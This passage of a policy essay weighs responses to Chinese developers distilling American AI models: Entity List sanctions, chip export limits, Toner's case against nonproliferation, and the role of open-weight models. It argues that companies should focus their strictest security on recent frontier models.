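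Just Security argues for deterrence, because technical defences treat only the symptoms and distillers face almost no consequences. It proposes that the government start by adding the developers responsible to the Entity List. If the copying continued, the government would bar American cloud companies from supplying the listed developers with computing for training, and impose sanctions on individual engineers and proxy operators. Finally, it would freeze the developers' American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. At each stage, the government would say what the company had to do for the pressure to stop.

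The Commerce Department put Z.AI, one of the accused companies, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. The joint advisory accuses it of extracting billions of tokens from American models by the middle of 2026. The listing didn't deter Z.AI, but it was a punishment for something else, so the company couldn't have got off the list by giving up distillation. Other Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed to carry on the restricted activities. China could also retaliate by withholding rare minerals that American industry needs.

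The United States and China set a more encouraging precedent in September 2015. After American threats of sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye saw far fewer successful Chinese break-ins by 2016, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Deterrence may therefore work for a while, but it depends on showing who was responsible, which is easier with a distillation campaign that runs for months than with a single secret theft.

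Uren prefers chip limits because they restrict what a rival can build, however it obtained the knowledge. He notes that DeepSeek failed to train its V4 model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release considerably. But a small team needs only about sixteen chips to run a stolen model with a trillion weights, and export rules are unlikely to keep that many from an intelligence service. Chip limits can also make copying more attractive. The Straits Times reports that distillation appeals to Chinese developers partly because they are short of computing power.

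Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) questions how long measures to slow the spread can work. The cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, so each year more people can build one without stealing anything. Trying to stop them would require ever more intrusive controls. Toner would rather use the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws and screening orders for dangerous DNA. On this view, slowing the spread is still useful, but only if someone uses the extra time to prepare.

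Open-weight models are the strongest evidence for Toner's position. If anyone can download a model that trails the best by four to seven months, it seems wasteful to spend billions guarding the leading models' weights or to treat customers as suspects. Some rules already reflect this. The European code's security requirements don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, and the withdrawn export rule exempted open-weight models.

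Those who favor protecting models reply that free models would fall further behind without distillation, though outsiders can't tell how far. They have a stronger case for protecting unreleased models, which can be well ahead of any free model.

The American government wants more protection and more openness. According to Zhou, its response to Chinese open-weight models includes efforts to strengthen American ones. That could draw users away from Chinese models, but each release would also give everyone, including foreign militaries and criminals, another capable model they could use without the developer monitoring them.

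The open-weight argument is right about older models, because once a free equivalent exists, keeping the old weights secret protects little except the developer's trade secrets. The argument is much weaker for a model in its first few months or still in testing, so companies should concentrate their strictest and most disruptive security on those models. Anthropic already does something similar against distillation, applying its new filters to its more capable recent models but not to some older ones.
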